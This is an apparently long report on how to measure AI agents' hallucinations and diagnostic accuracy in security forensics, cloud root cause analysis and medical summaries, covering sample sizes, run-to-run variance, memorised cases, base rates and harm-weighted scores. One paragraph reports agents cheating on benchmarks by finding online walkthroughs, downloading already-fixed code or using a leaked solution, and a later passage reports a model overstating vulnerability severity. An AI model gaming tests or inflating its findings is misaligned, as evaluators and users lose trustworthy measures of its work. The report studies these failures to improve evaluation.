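Even resampling understates uncertainty when there are few cases. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns of this and notes that language model tests often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked its own version of the method by simulation, but only down to 20 clusters. Resampling also fails if no case contains a fabrication, because every draw then gives a rate of zero. The formula for zero counts still works if $n$ is the number of cases. Ten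 clean reports are compatible with fabrications in up to 26% of reports, and one clean report with fabrications in up to 95%.

Related cases can make a sample effectively smaller than its case count. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench are variations on 129 incident patterns. If an agent always did equally well on every variation of a pattern, the effective sample size would be 129, and the intervals would be about two and a half times as wide as for 794 independent cases. ABF-Bench's tasks all come from the Bybit theft, so they can measure how well an agent traces that theft but are a sample of one for thefts in general. Yu and colleagues are preparing further cases for this reason.

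### Different results from the same evidence

An agent can also get different results when it repeats a case. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in business software, traces this variation to early choices whose effects accumulate. Scores varied most on tasks that used several applications, since two runs could diverge at more points. An investigation has many such points, because the first log an agent opens affects what it searches for next.

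Yu and colleagues ran some of their agents twice. Recall on a single task varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for their own harness and 0.17 for Codex. Two runs of the harness on the same task would typically differ by about 0.25, which could turn a good result into a mediocre one. The averages over all the tasks agreed to within 0.01, because lucky and unlucky runs mostly cancelled out. A user with only one case therefore can't rely on a benchmark's average, even if that average is fairly stable.

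Mulder's tests have only one case to average over. The table gives the lowest and highest of three runs with each model, from the documentation of *mulder*:

| Model | Full match | Detection | Claims that the key contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45–50% | 90–95% | 5–10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35–50% | 80–95% | 20–25% |
| GLM-5 | 20–25% | 75–90% | 10–25% |

Opus has the best medians, but a developer who ran each model once could have seen Kimi K3 beat it on full matches by 50% to 45%. Publishing every run, as Mulder's developer does, lets readers notice this. A range over three runs is also narrower than it looks. If the runs are independent and ties are rare, a fourth run has an even chance of falling outside it. (Ties are common here, since every score is a multiple of 5%, so the chance is somewhat lower.)

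Larger benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable next word every time, did not remove the variation. Many papers report improvements about as large as this variation from one run each. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs over two weeks, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points.

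Repeating a case costs about as much as running a new one, so researchers have to choose. Suppose an agent's true recall varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.20, and between runs of the same case with one of 0.18. With $k$ cases and $r$ runs of each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2 + 0.18^2/r}{k}}$$

Running twenty cases once each gives a standard error of 0.06, while running four cases five times each gives 0.11 for the same number of runs. Repeating a case reduces only the error from variation between runs, so adding new cases is better for predicting results elsewhere. A few repeats are still needed to learn how much one run can be trusted.

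### When the model already knows the case

More runs don't help if the answers were in the model's training data. Mulder's developer tested it on NIST's data leakage case, which has been public for years, along with its answers. Training data drawn from much of the web may include them. The model could then report the right serial number from memory, and a buyer could learn nothing from its score about how it would do on a disk that nobody has written about.

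Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this after removing the names of the victim, Bybit, and of the North Korean group blamed for the theft, Lazarus, from everything the agents could read. Claude Code still named the incident in 21 of the 31 transcripts they surveyed, Codex in 2 of 33, and the ABF harness in none of 33. A mention shows that the model has learned about the theft, but not that it has memorized any particular payment. We can infer even less from the absence of a mention. Codex and the harness use the same model, so the harness's model had presumably learned about the theft too and had no occasion to mention it.

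An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for this. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose solutions are secret strings, GPT-5 used online walkthroughs to solve puzzles three times, and o3 did so once. On a test of software repair, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the program and read how someone else had fixed the fault. In another case, agents found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common, and the search may have missed some cases.

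Looking up answers and remembering them from training are problems that need different solutions. Mulder's agents have no network access, so they can't look up answers, but the model may still remember them. Testing a model on a case published after its training prevents memorisation, but the agent could still find the case online. Some agents, such as the one Fumero and colleagues built, need web searches to do their job, so blocking web access would change the agent being tested.

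The best protection is evidence that nobody outside the test has seen, like the evidence SANS's judges used in the last round of Find Evil!. Such evidence takes a lot of work to produce. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran automated attacks on eight live machines protected by a commercial security product, and each experiment took up to four hours. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made the product shut down new attacks before they left any traces, so several runs in a row produced almost no evidence. A case also stops being unseen once someone publishes it or a developer tunes an agent on it.

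Altering an existing case takes less work than building a new one. For SIR-Bench, a language model changed the names, regions, times and some of the techniques in each incident, and engineers rejected about 15% of the results because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. Running an agent on both the original and the altered version also tests for memorisation, because a large drop in score on the altered version suggests that the agent had memorised the original. But altered cases share the original's structure, so they add less to the sample than new ones. On a disk image, renaming a file consistently also means finding every log and database that mentions it.

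A third option is to keep the answer key private. This helps little with a famous case, as the Bybit transcripts show, and it prevents outsiders from finding the kinds of mistakes that reviewers have found in public keys. A practice from software security could partly help. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic publishes a hash for each software flaw it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code calculated from the flaw's details and published before them, so anyone can later recalculate it and confirm that the details haven't changed. A benchmark's developers could likewise publish a hash of the answer key, then release the key once the test is over.

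### How often is there anything to find?

Even a rate measured on many unseen cases can mislead if real attacks are rarer in practice than in the test. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for programs that raise an alarm for each suspicious log record. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million records a day, 20 of them from two attempted intrusions. If a program flags all 20 and one harmless record in 100,000, it raises ten false alarms, and two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it instead flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are right. Axelsson concluded that because harmless records are so much more common, the false alarm rate limits such programs far more than their ability to detect attacks. He expected a security officer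 who gets mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

The same calculation applies to an agent that judges whole cases. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are real attacks, $R$ the share of attacks the agent recognises and $D$ the share of harmless cases it dismisses. By Bayes' theorem, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)(1-D)}$$

The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested has an $R$ of 0.971 and a $D$ of 0.734, so it raises an alarm on 26.6% of harmless cases. If half of the cases are real attacks, the share is

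$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.971}{0.5 \times 0.971 + 0.5 \times 0.266} = \frac{0.4855}{0.6185} \approx 0.78$$

If one in a hundred is real, it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.971}{0.01 \times 0.971 + 0.99 \times 0.266} = \frac{0.0097}{0.2731} \approx 0.036$$

The table shows what this means for 10,000 alerts.

| Real attacks among the alerts | Attacks flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Alarms that are right |
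|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,855 | 1,330 | 78% |
| 10% | 971 | 2,394 | 29% |
| 1% | 97 | 2,633 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2,660 | 0.04% |

The last row is plausible. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from true attacks. But Begimher and colleagues say that the share of harmless cases in their benchmark, 40%, is close to what security teams see. The two figures may describe different stages, since a team filters out most raw alerts before anyone opens an investigation. However, the benchmark's mix partly reflects its design, because the researchers turned some harmless incidents into attacks by replaying malicious actions in them. A buyer needs to know the share of true attacks among the cases the agent will receive.

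The calculation also assumes that the agent dismisses harmless cases at the same rate everywhere. SIR-Bench's harmless cases are meant to look suspicious, so ordinary ones might be easier to dismiss. The 73.4% may itself be too high, since the paper's figures for the four types of attack average 68.6% when weighted by the number of harmless cases. At 68.6%, the two results would be 76% and 3.0%.

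An agent whose alarms are nearly all false can still be useful as a filter. If one alert in 100 were a real attack, the agent would cut 10,000 alerts to 2,730 and miss only three of the 100 attacks. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.96% would be harmless. But letting the same agent disconnect computers on its own would be reckless.

Hallucination rates for findings depend on the mix of cases too. Suppose the example agent invents two findings in every case, and reports nothing else when no attack took place. If every test case is like the example, its fabrication rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. If only one case in a hundred involves an attack, the same agent produces 200 fabrications and 14 other findings over 100 cases, a rate of 93%. A benchmark in which every case contains an attack can't show this difference, which is a good reason to include many cases without one.

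### Confirmation in the field

The alternative to known cases is to run an agent on real ones and have experts check its findings. Software flaws are the best source of such evidence, because a program's maintainers can usually tell whether a reported flaw is real.

In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, received a report on its 178,000 lines of code from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent several hours on them and agreed that only one was a vulnerability, which it rated as low in severity. Three were false positives describing behaviour already documented by curl, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that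 it didn't call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

One success in five is weak evidence of a low rate, because the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. Curl is also an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to 200 or 300 fixes in the preceding months, so few easy flaws remained. By Axelsson's argument, fewer real flaws mean a larger share of false reports. Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he considered AI tools in general much better at finding flaws than any older kind of code analyser.

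A larger test followed in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| A real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only five (11%) were right about what kind. Most of the errors were therefore overclaims rather than inventions. The team had also become stricter since the spring about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, which may explain part of the difference between 20% and 11%.

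Anthropic's own totals are far larger. Its models had reported 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. With so many reviews, sampling error is well under one percentage point. But the company gives priority to serious flaws, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample of the candidates. If all the unreviewed candidates were false, 16% of all candidates would be real flaws, and if they were all real, the figure would be 99%. The true rate is probably much closer to 99%, but the reviews can't establish that.

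The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Stricter definitions give lower figures. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions the high rates. Garrity, who works at the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, which is convincing evidence that Claude exaggerates severity. Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, but these counts are weaker evidence. Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or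 if someone has edited the details, and an unfixed flaw may be waiting for a volunteer to fix it. By November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

None of these figures includes misses. After the May scan found one vulnerability in curl, other people kept looking, and a later release fixed 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of the 18 had been in the code since 2001 and was presumably there when Mythos scanned it. By the time of Stenberg's November post, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Field confirmation can measure how many of an agent's reports are right, on evidence that nobody prepared for the agent, but only a known case gives the total number of things the agent should have found.

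### Comparing two agents on the same cases

Supporters of benchmarks reply that a score can be useless as a forecast and still show which of two agents is better. If both agents examine the same cases, an unusually hard case lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* therefore resamples tasks for both agents together, calculating the difference between their scores on each set of tasks drawn. The resulting interval is for the difference, and it can be narrow even when each agent's own score is very uncertain.

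In ABF-Bench's paired comparison, the harness beat the breadth-first tracing program on only seven of 31 tasks. If the two were equally good and never tied, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about one time in 300. The tasks overlap somewhat, so the true odds are less extreme, but the program's lead on this theft is probably real, regardless of how either would score on other thefts.

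The cancellation works only if the cases affect both agents equally, which they may not if one model remembers the answers better than the other. A change in the base rate of attacks can even reverse a ranking. An invented rival to the SIR-Bench agent recognises only 85% of attacks but dismisses 95% of harmless cases. If missing an attack does as much harm as ten false alarms, then over 10,000 cases, half of them attacks, the SIR-Bench agent misses 145 attacks and raises 1,330 false alarms. Its total harm equals that of 2,780 false alarms, and the rival's equals that of 7,750. If only 1% of cases are attacks, the totals are about 2,660 and 645, so the rival is clearly better. A buyer can redo this calculation with local figures.

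## Does a low hallucination rate mean a good diagnosis?

With its check switched on, the agent in the office case reported 11 findings and invented none of them. Responders who acted on its report could still fail, because it may have missed the backdoor. An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion from true findings, for instance by attributing a break-in to an email attachment when the intruder logged in with a stolen password. Or it might correctly attribute the break-in to a stolen password, but only because stolen passwords are common, without opening the login records. The hallucination rate could be zero in all of these cases. The best evidence on how often these problems occur comes from AI systems that write up or diagnose patients, and from agents that look for the causes of computer failures.

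### Errors that could change a patient's treatment

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write medical notes from consultation transcripts and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior doctor settled disagreements.

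| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate was only about twice the hallucination rate. This is because the omission rate is relative to the length of the transcript, which is much longer than the note that summarises it, while the hallucination rate is relative to the length of the note.

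Omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors that Asgari and colleagues found, so a clinic that monitored only hallucinations would miss more than three-quarters of the errors that could change someone's treatment. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. This is right for a single error, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but omissions were much more common.

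The 450 notes came from 18 experiments, most with different instructions to the model, on the same 25 transcripts. Experiment 8 produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while Experiment 11 produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Anyone who chose between them by major hallucinations alone would pick Experiment 8 because of a one-sentence difference, despite its ten major omissions.

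The 1.47% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems, because Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and were improving the instructions for their own product. Their grading of harm is more useful, but few studies do this yet. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients.

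### When one error is worse than three

Radiologists have gone further and built harm into the score. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, use a language model to compare an AI-written chest X-ray report with a reference report. The model lists the abnormal findings in both and gives each a weight:

- 1 if it is urgent
- 0.5 if it isn't urgent but would change the patient's care
- 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action
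- 0 if it is harmless or normal for the patient's age

Let $W$ be the total weight of the findings in the reference report, $C$ the credit for those the AI report also contains, and $E$ the weight of its false findings. The score is

$$\frac{C - E}{W}$$

A perfect report scores 1. A report that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0. (Baharoon and colleagues rescale negative scores so that they never fall below −1.)

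Suppose an X-ray shows a tension pneumothorax, which is trapped air that is collapsing a lung and can kill the patient. It also shows a small nodule and a harmless extra rib, so $W$ is 1.75. Two invented reports describe it:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Tension pneumothorax (1) | Missed | Found |
| Nodule (0.5) | Found | Found |
| Extra rib (0.25) | Found | Missed |
| False minor findings (0.25 each) | None | Two |
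| Errors | 1 | 3 |
| Hallucination rate | 0/2 = 0% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Weighted score | 0.75/1.75 = 0.43 | (1.5 − 0.5)/1.75 = 0.57 |

Report A has fewer errors than Report B and no hallucinations, but a patient could die if a doctor relied on it. The weighted score correctly ranks Report B higher.

But Report B's lead is small. A third false minor finding would lower its score to 0.43, a tie, and a fourth would put it behind. These weights make missing a tension pneumothorax exactly as bad as four trivial errors, which few doctors would agree with. The rule for wrong details is just as debatable. A finding with weight $w$ and one significant wrong detail scores $w^2/(w + 0.5)$, so a report that places the pneumothorax in the wrong lung still gets two-thirds of the credit for it.

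*RadMatch* (2026) mostly avoids this problem by counting errors. It sorts findings into four tiers (critical, urgent, notable and routine) and counts misses and false findings separately across the top three. This main count treats a critical error the same as a notable one, but the metric also gives recall and precision for critical and urgent findings alone. Report A missed the one finding that mattered most, so its recall on that measure is zero, however many trivial errors Report B makes. People still have to decide which tier a finding belongs in, but they don't have to decide how many trivial errors are as bad as a death.

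### Right details, wrong diagnosis

A report can also get the important details right and still reach the wrong conclusion. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested cooperating agents that recommend stroke treatment. In one published failure, the output identified the relevant details, but a hallucination led to the wrong recommendation. Such a report might look mostly correct if each finding were scored separately.

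Agents that order tests can go wrong without inventing anything, because they decide which facts they see. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests this with 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent, or a human doctor, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. The scoring covers whether the diagnosis is right and how much the tests would have cost. Doctors with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. The cases are unusually difficult, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to doctors' everyday accuracy.

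The cost figure discourages an agent from ordering every test, but a cheap investigation isn't always a good one. *CDPR* (2026) trained a small model to order tests at low cost. Across three sets of cases, it had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average cost. But on the hardest set, a larger model that tended to order more tests was right more often (34% of the time against 30%). An agent that orders too few tests may still describe the results it has without error.

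*Safe to Stop?* (2026) sets explicit limits on when an agent may finish. It uses records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, whose conditions fall into nine diagnoses. The agent should decide at least 70% of the cases itself and be wrong in no more than 25% of those. An agent exactly at both limits would misdiagnose 17.5% of all the patients, and it could do so without making a single false statement about their test results. If an agent requests a scan that no doctor ordered at the time, the records contain no result for it, so the test can't show whether the agent's choice was better.

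### Wrong causes from correctly read data

Engineers who run large online services diagnose failures through what they call root cause analysis. One slow database can make a dozen other programs fail, and the engineer has to work back from those failures to the database. The OpenRCA benchmark has 335 recorded failures from a telecoms service, a bank and an online market. The agent can search performance measurements, logs and records of individual requests. Depending on the question, it must name the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or a combination of these.

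In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on all 335 failures with the benchmark's own agent software. They used a language model to classify what went wrong in each run, and people verified its classifications. The most common problem was what they call hallucination in interpretation, in which the agent retrieves real measurements but gives a plausible explanation that the measurements don't support. In this report's terms, that is a misreading or an overclaim, and seldom a fabrication.

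| Model | Runs in which the agent misread data | Runs fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.3% | 8.4% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 72.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 3.9% |

Across the five models, 482 of the 1,675 runs had no such misreading, but only about 125 runs were fully right. Even if all 125 were among the 482, that leaves about 357 runs (21%) in which the agent read the data correctly but still failed to give a complete answer. Other problems that Kim and colleagues recorded help explain this. The agent skipped a relevant component or measurement in 64% of runs and mistook a symptom for the cause in 40%.

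These models date from 2025, but a newer one had similar trouble even when a program did much of the data reading for it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) used a fixed program to pick out the abnormal measurements in advance and gave them to GPT-5.2. The faulty component had abnormal measurements in 69 of 70 failures from the online market, but the agent fully solved 12.

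To find out why, Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the right answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. If the agent found one, they classed the failure as a gap in reasoning, and otherwise as ambiguous data. This method tends to overcount reasoning gaps, because someone who knows the answer can usually find evidence for it, even if that evidence points equally well to other components. The 69 of 70 therefore doesn't mean that an ideal investigator could have solved 69 cases.

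An experiment on a second installation of the same market gives a clearer example of bad reasoning from good data. The agent's instructions told it to favour the component whose trouble had started first, which sounds sensible. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted that instruction, the agent solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11, and its typical error in dating the fault fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that the earliest abnormal measurements were often left over from a previous fault. In that case the measurements were real and the agent could have quoted each one correctly, so no check on individual findings would have helped. (This was one run of each version, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be chance.)

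Knowledge of the particular system helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had a model write rules for telling faults apart, based on failures at the first installation. With these rules, the agent solved 28 of the 78 cases at the second installation, a statistically significant improvement.

### Right causes without the evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without investigating it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) measures how often this happens when agents look for faults in company databases. It plants a fault and records the evidence path, which is the set of database objects that connect the fault to the visible problem. In the main example, a company's daily revenue reads $124 million when it should be $127 million, and no error message appears. The cause is an exchange-rate table that serves the previous day's rates. The evidence path consists of that table, the payments table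 that uses it and the revenue table built from the payments.

A log shows which of these objects the agent opened. Kwok and colleagues calculate

$$\text{evidence recall} = \frac{\text{objects on the path that the agent opened}}{\text{all objects on the path}}$$

If the agent names the right cause but its evidence recall is below one-half, they count the answer as a lucky guess. An agent that opens all three tables has a recall of 1. An agent that reads only the revenue figure and a log, then blames the exchange rates, gets the same mark for its answer but fails on evidence. (The paper gives this second agent a recall of 1/3. By the formula it should be zero, since neither object is on the path.)

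Seven models each made 128 attempts:

| Model | Right cause | Right causes that were lucky guesses | Average evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 15% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 17% | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 19% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 17% | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 31% | 23% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 16% | 0.84 |

Stronger models were right much more often, but the share of lucky guesses among their right answers hardly changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash opened slightly more of the path than GPT-5.6 Sol (last column) but was right less than a third as often, so relying on evidence alone can mislead.

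All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit error message. None of the 105 right answers in cases like the exchange rates, where a number was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, was a lucky guess. The agents apparently took the cause from the wording of the message when they could. That may be reasonable, since an experienced engineer might not trace a missing column through three tables either if the message named it. Kwok and colleagues also accept only one evidence path per case, and found that in seven of their 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. "Lucky guess" is therefore too harsh a name for some of these answers.

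Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Cloud-OpsBench* by accepting several routes to a diagnosis. They planted 754 faults in two online systems, for shopping and ticketing, and saved the diagnostic tools' output for each one so that every agent could investigate the same failures. For each fault, annotators listed the relevant facts and which combinations of them are enough. For example, a case might require fact 1 and either fact 2 or both facts 3 and 4. An agent can establish a fact from any tool output that shows it.

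Even so, GPT-5 gave the right cause on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. No model got more than 78% of cases right on the first system or 68% on the second, so at least four in ten of GPT-5's right answers lacked part of the evidence. That is more than twice the share in DataTrace, but the standard is stricter, since it requires a complete chain of evidence and DataTrace requires half. For example, when customers can't pay because a database has stopped accepting changes, the agent has to find which other services the payment service depends on, pick out the one that handles orders, and read its logs.

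In *OpenRCA 2.0*, the successor to OpenRCA, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the chain in a third way. They planted faults and followed the effects forward through the system to find the true path for each of 500 cases. On average, eleven models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the visible problem by a verified path in only 61.5%. So about one in five answers that named a faulty service had no sound explanation. The models named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

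How an agent reaches a right answer matters because an agent that guessed correctly may guess wrong next time. Examining the evidence may also make it more accurate. Kwok and colleagues trained a model with rewards for opening the relevant evidence, and the share of its right answers backed by enough evidence rose from 84% to 95%. Its accuracy also rose, from 29% to 37%. This is encouraging, but their main comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way but rewarded only for right answers, so some of the improvement may come from training in general.

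Wang and colleagues point out that if only the final answer counts, an agent that investigates well but makes one wrong inference at the end scores the same as an agent that never investigated. An engineer could finish the first agent's work in a few minutes but would get nothing from the second agent's report. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) therefore require agents to state how a fault spread as well as where it began, and classify the agents' reasoning errors. A stated path is easier to collect than a log of what the agent opened, but the agent could have guessed it.

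### What checking costs

If a hallucination rate doesn't tell engineers which diagnoses to trust, they have to check the diagnoses themselves. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* describes an October 2026 survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by the software company Splunk. Of the respondents, 62% often use AI agents to work out why a system failed, and more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right. While 85% think it is important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% say they can reliably catch it. Many report recovering from failures faster since adopting agents, but 14% report recovering more slowly.

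The article uses the term "verification tax" for the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't give a figure in hours. Splunk sells monitoring tools and its own agent for finding root causes, so it benefits when companies worry about monitoring their agents. The survey answers are also people's impressions of their own work. The survey is decent evidence that many teams use these agents without measuring them, but weak evidence about how much time the agents save or waste.

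A simple calculation shows what a team would need to measure. Suppose an engineer takes $T$ minutes to find a cause alone and $V$ minutes to check an agent's diagnosis, and the diagnosis is right with probability $q$. If it is wrong, the engineer starts again. The agent saves time on average if

$$V + (1-q)\,T < T, \quad \text{so} \quad V < qT$$

Agents in DataTrace were right 48% of the time on average. When a failure takes an hour to diagnose, an agent with that accuracy saves time if checking its diagnosis takes less than 29 minutes. At the 20.7% accuracy in OpenRCA 2.0, checking has to take less than about 12 minutes. These limits assume that the engineer recognises every wrong diagnosis and learns nothing from it. Missing a wrong diagnosis wastes more time, because the team then repairs the wrong thing.

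The hallucination rate directly affects only $V$, because each false finding sends the engineer to look for something that isn't there. A complete and accurate list of evidence also lowers $V$, which is the practical reason to score the route. Neither the hallucination rate nor the route score measures $q$.

### In defence of the simple rate

People can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep a plain hallucination rate because it is easier to measure. For many findings, a program or a junior analyst can check whether the evidence contains what the agent reported. Grading harm takes experts. Asgari and colleagues needed two doctors for every sentence, and they call human review on that scale unsustainable.

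The harm an error does also depends on its context. In *CRIMSON*, calcium in the wall of the aorta is harmless in a 75-year-old patient but may need attention in a 25-year-old. The invented address in the office case does great harm if responders block it automatically, but very little if someone looks it up first. Scores from benchmarks that weight harm differently can't be compared, and a developer who chooses the weights can favour a particular product, which is harder to do with a count of fabrications.

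Some evidence suggests that plain error counts work nearly as well as weighted ones. Baharoon and colleagues compared several scores with the number of significant errors that six radiologists had found in AI-written reports on 50 cases. Their weighted error count scored 0.77 to 0.80 across four sets of reports, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. The same count without weights scored 0.72 to 0.74, and with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. On one of the four sets, an older metric's plain count did slightly better than the weighted count.

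That test favored plain counts, however, because the radiologists' figure is itself a count in which a fatal error and a merely significant one each add 1. A score therefore gains little by telling them apart. In the researchers' other test, radiologists ranked competing reports on 30 difficult cases. The weighted score got all 30 right and the best rival got 10, but the weighted score had an advantage because the researchers had designed those cases around the principles of their own metric.

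The simple rate also tends to fall as other measures of quality improve. In Kim and colleagues' results, the model that misread data least often was the most accurate, and the one that misread it most often was the least accurate. The cooperating stroke agents hallucinated less than a single model (20.6% against 33.6%) and also omitted less (24.5% against 38.5%). A team that can track only one number could reasonably use this rate to compare versions of the same agent. But the rate can be misleading, since in the work on doctors' notes, the experiment with the fewest major hallucinations wasn't the safest.

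The claim that rates are comparable is the weakest part of this defence. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must reflect differences in system quality, but a reader can't tell how much comes from different definitions of hallucination. If most errors are harmless, a plain count also mainly measures harmless errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had, on average, little potential for harm.

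### Numbers to publish beside the rate

The reasonable compromise is to keep the rate and add numbers for what it leaves out:

| What the rate leaves out | Number to add | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm an error could do | Misses and false findings at each level of urgency | Experts who grade the answer key before the test and the false findings after it |
| Whether the findings lead to the right conclusion | Share of cases with the right cause | An agreed cause for each case |
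| Whether the agent examined the evidence | Share of right causes for which it opened enough evidence | A log of its steps and a list of acceptable routes |
| What the report costs its reader | Minutes to confirm or reject a diagnosis, and share of wrong ones caught | Timed trials with engineers, including some wrong diagnoses |

The second number usually takes the least work to measure, because whoever plants a fault already knows the cause. The last probably takes the most work, and the teams in Splunk's survey need it most.

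Grading by urgency would change how the office report is judged. Suppose experts had marked five of the 20 items in the answer key as urgent, and the agent found two of them. If one of those two contains a long program name, the software check deletes it along with two non-urgent true findings. The fabrication rate then falls from 12.5% to zero, but the number of urgent items found also falls, from two to one.

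Weighting findings by urgency wouldn't necessarily make the check harder to justify, though. Suppose an urgent finding counts as much as four ordinary ones (the ratio between weights of 1 and 0.25 in *CRIMSON*). The three deleted true findings then count as six ordinary findings. If the invented address is also urgent and the nonexistent file is ordinary, the two deleted fabrications count as five. The break-even penalty is then 6/5, or 1.2, compared with 1.5 when every finding counts the same, so the check becomes slightly easier to justify.
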